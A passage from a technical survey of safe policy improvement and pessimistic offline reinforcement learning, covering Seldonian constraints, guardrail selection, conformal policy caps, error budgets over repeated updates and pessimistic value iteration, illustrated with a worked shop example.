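### Constraints other than average reward

The split between search and test works for any quantity that the analyst can bound from data. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalised it into a framework that they called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm a must satisfy

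Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random dataset. Setting g(π) = V(π_b) − V(π) gives safe policy improvement with ζ = 0. A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own δ.

In one example, the algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other with approximately 95% probability. In another example, the algorithms adjusted insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and g measured any increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to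 six months of data.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same design to language models. They train a candidate to give helpful answers while keeping an upper bound on its average harm score below a limit. They inflate this bound because evaluating many versions on the same data tends to underestimate harm. They then return the candidate only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts. If it fails, the practitioner chooses what to do and may go back to the original model. The harm scores come from another model trained on human comparisons, so the guarantee covers the average score, not harm itself.

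### Testing many policies on all the data

When the data are split and effects are small, a policy that looks safe in one part of the log may miss the threshold in the other only because each part is noisy. The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which tests every policy on all the data but allows each of k tests an error probability of only δ/k. With thousands of policies, this makes real improvements hard to detect.

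*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method between these two, for experiments with several outcomes. The user names a goal to improve and guardrails that must not deteriorate by more than a stated proportion. For each policy and guardrail, the method computes a lower bound on the paired difference from the baseline. It then goes through the policies, adds random noise to each one's worst bound, and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold centred on zero. It stops once it has kept a set number. It then recomputes the bounds for the kept policies without noise and returns the one with the best estimated result on the goal among those that pass on every guardrail. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

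The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. The noise ensures that changing a single row hardly alters the probability of keeping any particular set of policies, so the selection cannot depend much on chance variation in particular rows. A slightly stricter error level compensates for the dependence that remains. With the settings Cho and colleagues used, an allowed error of 10% becomes about 8%.

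SNPL was tested on a text-message notification experiment at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. The goal was to improve user retention. The two guardrails were on retention and on messaging costs, which could rise by at most 50%. A Bonferroni correction over all policies and both guardrails would place each bound about 4.1 standard errors below its estimate. Keeping at most ten policies reduces that distance to about 2.6 standard errors. With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 rows, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. None of the policies SNPL returned violated a guardrail.

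SNPL's advantage over the Bonferroni method depends on the signals being weak. With approximate bounds and 4,000 rows, the Bonferroni method produced larger average gains on the same problem. In a synthetic test with stronger effects and 500 policies, the Bonferroni method found an acceptable policy in 63% of runs and SNPL in only 19%, because the noise SNPL adds did more harm than the Bonferroni correction would have.

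### Limiting a policy instead of rejecting it

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace the accept-or-reject decision with a limit on how far the candidate may depart from a policy already known to be safe. Writing π₀ for the safe policy and π for the candidate, they deploy

π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π(a|x), β π₀(a|x) ).

A very small cap β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the candidate. Suppose the shop's candidate shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. With β = 1, the capped values are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. C's share rises to 5%, although both the candidate and the baseline show it only 1% of the time, so the result is not a simple mixture of the two policies.

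To choose β, the method starts with the smallest cap and increases it. At each value it reweights the logged data to estimate the average loss of the capped policy, where the loss might be 1 for a violated constraint and 0 otherwise. It adds one imaginary observation with the largest possible loss, and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit α. The guarantee is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

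where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap would change if one data point were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a biological design problem. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share under control, and moderate caps led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

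This guarantee limits the average loss over datasets, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the method returns an unacceptable policy. An average loss of 0.05 could mean that nine logs in ten lead to a policy with no violations and the tenth to a policy that violates the constraint half the time. The method also needs a safe policy whose loss is already within the limit. If the shop counted every visitor who didn't buy as a loss, it would need to know the baseline's true rate of missed sales to set the limit at that level, but the log gives only an estimate of that rate, 0.488.

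### Replacing the policy again and again

Organisations usually make more than one improvement, and if each test has an error probability of δ, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. The 2015 paper wrongly claimed that this chance was at most 2δ over any number of repetitions. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ for k repetitions, the sum of the individual error probabilities, capped at 1. With monthly tests at δ = 0.05, the limit after a year is 60% rather than the 10% first claimed, and after 20 tests it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the limit for a year would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. They share training data, however, and the erratum left open whether this smaller limit still holds.

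One remedy is to divide a single error budget among all the tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and suggests allowing test k an error probability of δ/[k(k+1)]. These add up to at most δ, however many tests are run. At δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00045, so later candidates need much stronger evidence to pass. In one simulated case, a real improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the 0.05 level but less than a 5% chance at the level of the tenth test.

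In the synthetic experiments, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs that accepted any non-improving change from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But it also lowered final performance, and nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference. Where accepting a useless change does little harm, the stricter budget may not be worth the missed improvements.

Medical regulators face a related problem called *bio-creep*, in which machine learning software gradually declines in quality over a series of approved updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules without error guarantees. Procedures that control errors over the whole series can prevent it, but their guarantees require data from the same distribution throughout (*Learning how to approve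 updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, 2020).

Quality can decline over repeated replacements even if every test result is correct. Suppose each new policy may be worse than its predecessor by up to ζ = 0.02. After ten replacements, the current policy could be 0.20 worse than the original baseline. With ζ = 0, the average reward could not fall this way, but performance on one kind of case still could if gains on other cases offset the loss.

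*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses a test for language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts. The test accepts a revision if the average score rises by a set margin and no task category falls more than a tolerance η below its reference score. If the reference is the preceding version, each update can lower the same category by another η. With η = 0.05 and two categories, ten updates could lower one category by 0.50 and raise the other by 0.70, while the average rose at every step. If the reference is the starting version, no category's true score falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level, however many updates there are, where ε is the largest estimation error. The 2ε allows for errors in both the starting estimate and the current one. Using each category's best score so far as the reference protects later gains in the same way.

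Hamm and Zhang tested these rules with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that revised a prompt for six categories of arithmetic and geometry tasks. They counted a category as lost if its score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting level. Two rules that checked only the average lost a category in 13 of 30 runs, while the two rules that used a fixed starting score or a best score as the reference lost none in 30. In one run, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so evaluating only that prompt would have missed them.

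Comparing each version with its predecessor also lost no category in 15 runs, but those runs had only about four accepted updates each, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence against this comparison comes from the proof and from simulations with 300 decisions per run. When improvements in some categories strongly tended to harm others, comparing with the predecessor lost a category in 20–58% of simulated runs, versus under 1% with the starting and best-score references. Protecting categories reduced the gains in the language-model runs, where the average score rose by 0.44 when the rule accepted anything that looked better, by 0.37 with the starting reference, and by 0.34 with the best-score reference.

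## How does pessimism work in contextual bandits?

The methods described so far search for a candidate policy and then test it. Pessimism accounts for uncertainty during the search by picking the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. A policy with little supporting data is therefore chosen only if its estimated value is much higher than that of the alternatives.

The simplest version applies when there is only one context. For an action a with nₐ rows and observed mean r̂ₐ, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of r̂ₐ ± bₐ, where

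bₐ = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2nₐ) )

and K is the number of actions. The factor 2K divides the failure probability among the two ends of the K intervals, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the running example gives:

| Action | Observed mean | Width b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.448 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.163 | 0.437 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.489 | 0.311 |

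The rule picks A, whose estimated value of 0.50 is below the baseline's 0.512. The shop would stop showing the two offers that seem to sell better and would expect to lose about one sale per hundred visitors. Pessimism limits how bad the chosen policy can be but does not ensure that the policy improves on the baseline.

The choice also depends on the amount of data and the type of bound. If the observed means stayed the same as the log grew, the rule would switch to B at about 1,250 rows and to C at about 2,700. Exact binomial bounds at the same joint confidence level are about 0.46 for A, about 0.47 for B and about 0.38 for C, so the rule would already choose B if it used them.

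### Twice the uncertainty of the comparison policy

Suppose that every interval contains its true mean. Let â be the chosen action and π any comparison policy. Then

V(â) ≥ r̂_â − b_â ≥ Σₐ π(a)(r̂ₐ − bₐ) ≥ V(π) − 2 Σₐ π(a) bₐ.

The first step uses the interval for â. The second holds because the highest lower bound is at least as high as any average of the lower bounds. The third holds because each observed mean is at most bₐ below the true mean. The chosen action is therefore worse than π by at most twice the average width under π, and actions that π never takes do not affect this limit.

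With the baseline as the comparison policy, the average width is 0.90 × 0.052 + 0.09 × 0.163 + 0.01 × 0.489, or about 0.066. The rule thus achieves safe policy improvement with δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of about 0.13. This guarantee is weak because "Always A" differs from the baseline for only a tenth of visitors, so it could never do worse than the baseline by more than 0.10. The calculation counts the uncertainty about A in full, although both policies show A to most visitors. Comparing directly with the baseline avoids this.

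Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, prove the same result for any set of policies, given an estimate V̂(π) and a width R(π) that are valid for all of them at once. They also explain why maximising the plain estimate has no such guarantee. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one with the highest estimate, the loss is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

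The first bracket is the estimation error for a single fixed policy. The second cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The third is the winner's curse, which is the estimation error for π̂, the policy that happened to look best. Limiting this error requires accurate estimates for every policy in the set. Subtracting R(π) from each estimate before maximising removes that requirement and leaves a loss of at most 2R(π*).

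### Counterfactual risk minimisation

When there are many contexts, few rows share the same one, so the analyst usually estimates the value of whole policies with importance weights. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, limit each weight to at most M and subtract a multiple of the estimate's standard error. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method maximises

V̂_M(π) − λ √( Var(u) / n ), with uᵢ = min(M, wᵢ) rᵢ,

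where V̂_M(π) is the average of the uᵢ and Var(u) is their sample variance.

The choice of policy can depend on the penalty λ. If the shop considers only the three policies that each always show a single offer, and doesn't clip the weights, the standard errors are 0.017 for A, 0.079 for B and 0.282 for C. The method picks C when λ is below about 1, B when it is between 1 and 1.6, and A when it is higher.

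The objective comes from a bound that holds for every policy in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √( 18 Var(u) Q / n ) − 15MQ / (n − 1).

Here Q = ln(10N/δ), and N is a covering number, roughly the number of policies in the class that behave differently on a sample. As with the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues, clipping keeps the lower bound valid when rewards are non-negative. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the bound tightens at a rate of 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n.

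The constants are too large for the bound to be useful on small logs. Even with N = 1 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is nearly ten standard errors. With M = 100 and the shop's 1,000 rows, the last term is about 8, although no policy's value can exceed 1. Swaminathan and Joachims chose λ and M using held-out data and rules of thumb, so their experiments test the objective rather than the guarantee.

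The method also depends on how the analyst codes the rewards. Suppose the shop recorded a sale as 0 and a missed sale as −1. A policy that always showed D, the offer missing from the log, would have a weight of zero on every row. Its estimate would be 0, the best possible, with no variance to penalise. Shifting the rewards so the worst outcome is 0 fixes this, because avoiding the logged actions then gives the lowest possible estimate.

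Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four datasets in which each example can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the training examples. To build the log, they had this policy propose labels for each training example four times. The log recorded how many labels were wrong, but not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs.

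| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped weights only | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Clipped weights and variance penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Supervised learning from the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty produced a statistically significant improvement on every dataset. It accounted for about half of the gain over the logging policy on TMC, but most of the gain on the other three datasets came without it. When the researchers made the logging policy nearly deterministic, the learned policy only matched the logging policy's most probable labels.

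### Correcting the weights

Later methods replaced the variance penalty with a change to the weights. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a small constant κ to every propensity:

V̂_IX(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) rᵢ / (μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) + κ).

This is the implicit exploration estimator, so called because the constant has much the same effect as a behaviour policy that explored a little more. On average the estimate is too low by κC(π), where

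C(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a) / (μ(a|x) + κ) ].

The shortfall is largest for policies that earn their rewards from rarely logged actions, so the estimate is already pessimistic.

The proof relies on an asymmetry. When rewards are non-negative, a few huge weights can push an estimate far above the true value, but nothing can push it equally far below. The constant κ controls the upward errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all N policies in a class exceed their true values by at most ln(N/δ)/(2κn). This allowance is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound, and no further penalty is needed. For any comparison policy π in the class, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

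V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2κC(π) − ln(2N/δ) / (κn)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Earlier guarantees generally required every propensity to exceed some minimum, and could become useless if the behaviour policy never took some action in even one context. Here, a context in which the behaviour policy never takes π's action adds at most twice that context's frequency to the possible loss.

Gabbianelli and colleagues tested the estimator on logs built from a million letter-recognition examples, using 20 behaviour policies and 20 values of κ. It worked well for most values of κ. An earlier method that subtracts a penalty based on inverse propensities needed careful tuning, because some propensities were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The older technique of raising all small propensities to a fixed minimum worked about as well as implicit exploration, whose main advantage over it is its proof.

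Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a bound for a whole family of corrected weights and then looked for the correction that made it tightest. This led them to the estimator

V̂_LS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/η) ln(1 + η wᵢrᵢ).

The logarithm barely changes small values but shrinks large ones. With η = 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, the shop's weighted rewards of 1.11, 11.1 and 100 become 1.09, 9.5 and 45.

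The betting argument gives a short proof of the bound. If X is a weighted reward, (1 + ηX)/(1 + ηV(π)) averages 1. The product of these ratios over n independent rows also averages 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln(1 + ηV(π)) ≥ ηV̂_LS(π) − ln(1/δ)/n.

This is a betting bound with the stake fixed in advance through η. Sakhi and colleagues prove that it is never looser than the implicit exploration bound with κ = η/2.

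The next table applies these corrections to the shop's log.

| Estimate | Always A | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weights | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Weights clipped at 10 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.080 |
| Implicit exploration, κ = 0.069 | 0.464 | 0.339 | 0.101 |
| Implicit exploration, κ = 0.016 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.310 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, η = 0.032 | 0.491 | 0.514 | 0.361 |

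Every correction rules out C, but the choice between A and B depends on the constant. The value κ = 0.069 comes from the formula Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend, √(ln(2N/δ)/n), and κ = 0.016 is half of η. Picking B does not certify that it improves on the baseline, because its lower bound from logarithmic smoothing, after allowing for three candidates, is about 0.39, below the baseline's 0.512.

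On one dataset, Sakhi and colleagues measured the gap between each bound and the true value, as a fraction of the true value. With 256 rows, the gap was 0.36 for logarithmic smoothing, 0.37 for implicit exploration and 1.00 for the self-normalised bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues. With 16,384 rows, the gaps fell to 0.035, 0.041 and 0.257.

They also compared selection rules on 110 logs from 11 datasets. Each rule chose among a deliberately faulty behaviour policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. Rules using plain or self-normalised estimates sometimes chose a policy worse than the behaviour policy, but the pessimistic rules never did. Logarithmic smoothing chose the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. The candidates included the behaviour policy, so a cautious rule always had a safe option.

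### Paying for distance from a prior

The term ln(N/δ) grows with the number of policies, and a class with continuous parameters has infinitely many. One solution is to divide the failure probability δ unequally among the policies. If policy π receives a share P(π), ln(N/δ) becomes ln(1/(P(π)δ)), so policies with larger shares have smaller allowances for error. The analyst must fix the shares before seeing the data.

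PAC-Bayesian bounds extend this idea to infinite classes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They treat a policy as a distribution Q over simple rules, each of which maps every context to one action. The learning method then maximises

V̂(Q) − KL(Q‖P) / (ηn),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior P. The prior usually represents the behaviour policy, which makes large departures from it expensive. After *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* brought this approach to logged bandit data, Gabbianelli and colleagues derived a version that compares the learned policy with any other and does not need a minimum propensity. Sakhi and colleagues then obtained a tighter lower bound on value by smoothing the inverse propensities logarithmically.

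With a single context, the best Q gives each action a probability proportional to P(a) exp(ηnV̂ₐ), where V̂ₐ is the smoothed estimate for always playing a. If the prior is the shop's baseline, the resulting policy shows A to 83% of visitors, B to 17% and C to almost none. Its estimated value from the observed means is 0.517, slightly above the baseline's 0.512. The guarantee is much weaker, at about 0.40 with δ = 0.05.

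With more data, such bounds can certify an improvement without a held-out test. Sakhi and colleagues learned policies from 200 logs. On average, the policies closed 37% of the gap between the behaviour policy's value and a perfect reward, and the bounds alone certified 26%. Implicit exploration produced equally good policies but weaker guarantees.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies two limits of this single-batch analysis. The analysis does not allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives, and its variance-like term does not vanish even if the behaviour policy is already optimal. The paper changes the objective and the estimator to allow learning over successive batches with faster convergence.

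### Which actions must the log contain?

Much of the earlier theory assumed *uniform overlap*, meaning that the behaviour policy gives at least some minimum probability to every action that any policy in the class might take. Jin and colleagues show that only the comparison policy needs this. They study policies that choose one action in each context, and subtract a penalty from a doubly robust estimate. The penalty's main part is

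β · (1/n) √( Σᵢ 1/μ(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ) ),

which depends on the propensities of the actions π would choose, not on the rewards.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least C* in every context. The loss relative to the best policy is then at most about √(d/(C*n)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the policy class. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors across all problems satisfying this condition. The bound holds even if the behaviour policy rarely or never takes bad actions. It also extends to logs from adaptive systems that gradually stop trying actions that perform poorly.

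The theorem's β is very conservative. For the shop's log it is about 55, which makes the penalty for "always A" about 1.8. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing β by cross-validation in practice. Their method also requires known propensities. If the analyst must estimate them, the rare actions have the least reliable estimates and the largest influence on the penalty, and Jin and colleagues leave this case open.

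If a policy takes an action with zero propensity in even one logged context, their method assigns it a value of minus infinity. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) instead assumes the worst possible reward in that context and keeps the information from all the others. If the missing action affects 1% of visitors, this assumption lowers the estimated chance of a sale by at most one percentage point. The lower bounds can therefore remain informative even when no policy in the class has full overlap.

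Wan and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy, not just its mean, so the analyst can choose a policy by its variance or its average over the worst outcomes as well as by its expected reward. The loss shrinks at the same rate in n as it does for the mean, which is the best possible rate, but the constants can be much larger. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error allowance for the mean equals the error in the estimated distribution, while the allowance for the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20 times that error.

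### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that choose the action with the highest value of

r̂ₐ + α/√nₐ.

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the highest-mean rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with few rows. They proved that all three are nearly minimax optimal, meaning that for given counts, each rule's worst-case expected loss relative to the best action is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest worst-case loss any rule can achieve.

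This is because the worst case depends on the action with the fewest rows. With ten rows for C, any rule may misjudge it by an amount on the order of 1/√10, or about 0.3. That error can lead a pessimistic rule to miss C when it is excellent, or an optimistic rule to choose C when it is poor. This is consistent with the result of Jin and colleagues, who consider only problems where the log covers the best policy.

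The rules do differ on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many rows. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many rows, which is stricter when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues showed that when a random subset of k actions has unlimited data and the others have one row each, the upper bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − 1/k. In their simulations with two actions, each rule was best on half of the problems, and the pessimistic rule's share grew quickly as they added actions.

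They also proved that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. Pessimism has an advantage only under a different criterion, which divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known, so a large loss is acceptable only if the log contains little information about the best action. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n). For the other two rules, it can exceed any constant multiple of √(ln n).

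Safe policy improvement measures loss against the baseline, which is another reason to prefer pessimism. When the baseline produced the log, the actions it takes most often have the most rows, so its average uncertainty is usually small and the pessimistic guarantee is relatively tight. In the running example, an optimistic rule would switch every visitor to C, even though the Hoeffding interval for C's true success rate extends down to 0.311, about 0.20 below the baseline's estimated value.

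All of these guarantees assume that the computer can find a policy whose score is the best or close to it. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a method that maximises a pessimistic value that also allows for limited shifts in the distributions of contexts and rewards. If the returned policy's score is within τ of the maximum, the bound on its loss increases by τ. For policy classes defined by linear constraints on the action probabilities, the search is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

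Finding a good policy is harder when policies have many parameters. Even without its variance penalty, the objective of Swaminathan and Joachims is not convex, so an optimiser can stop at a poor solution. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared a simpler objective, cLPI, with four pessimistic ones: the variance penalty, PAC-Bayesian learning with clipped weights, logarithmic smoothing, and exponential smoothing, which raises propensities to a power below 1. None of the four outperformed cLPI at any penalty strength tested. The paper attributes this to optimisation, because pessimism reduces the harm from statistical error but does not make a good policy easier to find.

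## How does pessimism carry over to decisions made in sequence?

In a contextual bandit, overrating an action does harm only where the policy takes that action. In a Markov decision process it also distorts earlier decisions. Value iteration, the standard planning method, works backwards from the last step. It computes Q(s,a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

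Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).

If the estimate of Q(s,a) is too high for one action, the maximum over actions at s is likely to select it, and the error spreads to the estimates for actions leading to s, as on the grid of Laroche and colleagues. Each earlier step also takes its own maximum over noisy estimates, so the winner's curse adds more upward bias to the error carried back from later steps.

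### A two-step example

Suppose the shop's website first sends each visitor to either an offer page or a catalogue. The offer page shows A, B or C, and its results are in the same 1,000 rows as before. The catalogue has a single layout, and 550 of the 1,000 visitors sent there bought something. The baseline chooses the page by a coin toss, so its estimated value is ½ × 0.512 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.531.

Plain value iteration gives the offer page a value of 0.80, because C has the highest observed mean. The resulting policy sends everyone to the offer page and shows them C, even though the 0.80 estimate comes from only ten observed transitions, eight of which ended in a sale.

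The pessimistic version subtracts a Hoeffding width from each estimate before taking the maximum. With four success rates to cover and δ = 0.05, the widths are √(ln(160)/(2n)):

| Page and action | Rows | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer page, A | 900 | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.447 |
| Offer page, B | 90 | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.432 |
| Offer page, C | 10 | 0.80 | 0.504 | 0.296 |
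| Catalogue | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

The offer page is now worth 0.447, so the policy sends everyone to the catalogue. The first step needs no penalty of its own, because the site controls which page a visitor sees.

If the true sale rate were 0.50 for all three offers and 0.55 for the catalogue, plain value iteration would choose the wrong page in nearly half of all logs, and the pessimistic version would in about 1%.

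### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, set out the general algorithm for problems with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with V̂ = 0 after the last step and repeats four operations for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

1. Estimate. For each state and action, add the expected reward to the expected value of V̂ at the next state, estimating both from the data.
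2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s,a). The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they exceed the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps together.
3. Truncate. Raise negative results to 0, and lower any result above H − h + 1 to that number, which is the most that the remaining steps can pay. Call the result Q̂_h(s,a).
4. Act greedily. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂_h(s,a), and make that number V̂_h(s).

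Because the penalty applies at every step, a poorly covered state's low value also lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to it. Methods that can collect new data usually add a bonus for uncertainty instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this bonus encourages the agent to visit uncertain regions and learn about them. With a fixed log, the agent cannot collect new data to correct an overestimate before the policy is deployed.

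### Why the loss is at most twice the penalties

Suppose the penalties do exceed all the estimation errors. Let T_h(s,a) be the result that the first operation would give if it used the true rewards and transition probabilities, with the same V̂ at the next step. The estimate lies within Γ_h of T_h, so subtracting Γ_h gives

0 ≤ T_h(s,a) − Q̂_h(s,a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s,a).

Truncation preserves both inequalities, because T_h itself lies between 0 and H − h + 1.

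The left inequality implies that V̂ never exceeds the true value of the returned policy π̂. This is immediate at the last step. If it holds at step h + 1, then T_h is at most the true value of taking action a and then following π̂, and Q̂_h is at most T_h. By induction, V(π̂) is at least the algorithm's estimate of it.

The right inequality limits how far that forecast can fall below the value of any comparison policy π. V̂_h(s) is the highest Q̂_h in the state, so it is at least the average of Q̂_h under π. Hence

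V^π_h(s) − V̂_h(s) ≤ E_π[ 2Γ_h(s,a) + V^π_{h+1}(s′) − V̂_{h+1}(s′) ],

where V^π_h(s) is the reward π earns from step h onwards. The last two terms are the same gap one step later. Substituting the inequality into itself until the steps run out leaves

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π[ Γ_h(s_h,a_h) ].

Jin, Yang and Wang state this for the best policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a discounted version for any comparison policy. Their version weights the penalty at step t by γᵗ and adds a small term to account for stopping after finitely many iterations.

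The expectation is over trajectories generated by π, not π̂. Without pessimism, the loss would also include the errors along π̂'s trajectories. This is the winner's curse again, which Jin, Yang and Wang call spurious correlation, and the left inequality removes it.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

In the two-step example, the loss relative to "always catalogue" is at most 2 × 0.050, or about 0.10, regardless of the number of C rows. Relative to the policy that sends everyone to the offer page and shows C, the bound is about 1.01, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. Pessimism can compete with any policy the log covers well, and the user need not know in advance which policy that is.

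As in bandits, the log only needs to cover the comparison policy, a condition that *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls single-policy coverage. The learned policy can therefore beat the policy that produced the log, and that policy's bad actions do not affect the bound if the comparison policy avoids them.

The coverage ratio of Rashidinejad and colleagues, also called the coverage coefficient, converts these penalties into rates. For a policy π, the coefficient C^π is the largest value of d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) over state-action pairs, where d^π(s,a) is again the discounted share of time π spends at the pair and μ(s,a) is now the pair's expected share of the log. For the second step of the example, the coefficient is 2 for "always catalogue" and 200 for the policy that always shows C. C* is the coefficient of the best policy.

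A short calculation connects the coefficient to the loss. Ignoring logarithms and the range of the values, the penalty for a pair is about 1/√(Nμ(s,a)), where N is the number of logged transitions. Since μ is at least d^π/C^π, the average penalty along π's path satisfies

Σ d^π(s,a) / √(Nμ(s,a)) ≤ √(C^π/N) Σ √d^π(s,a) ≤ √(SC^π/N).

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to a deterministic π, which uses only one action in each of the S states. The penalty scales with the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), and summing the discounted penalties contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The proof of Rashidinejad and colleagues also uses a fresh portion of the log for each of roughly 1/(1−γ) iterations, which multiplies the loss by a further 1/√(1−γ). The result is a loss of order √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) relative to the best policy.

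### Near-expert data and broad data

The table gives the rates that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved for the expected loss relative to the best policy, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds apply to every method.

| Problem | Coverage | Pessimistic method | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, one context | C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Bandit, one context | 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
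| Bandit, two or more contexts | any | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Markov decision process | C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1−γ)⁴N) | S/((1−γ)²N) + √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) |
| Markov decision process | larger C* | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | the same as in the row above |

With one context and C* below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log on average, so copying the most frequent action is almost always right. If the best action has a propensity of 0.9, as A does in the shop's log, 20 rows are enough to bring the expected loss below 0.00004. Pessimism does worse here because it still weighs the observed rewards, which can be misleading. But to rely on copying, the user has to know that the most frequent action is the best one. When C* exceeds 2, copying can fail completely, while the pessimistic rate still holds. Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that no single penalty size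 gives the optimal rate both for C* below 2 and for C* above 2.

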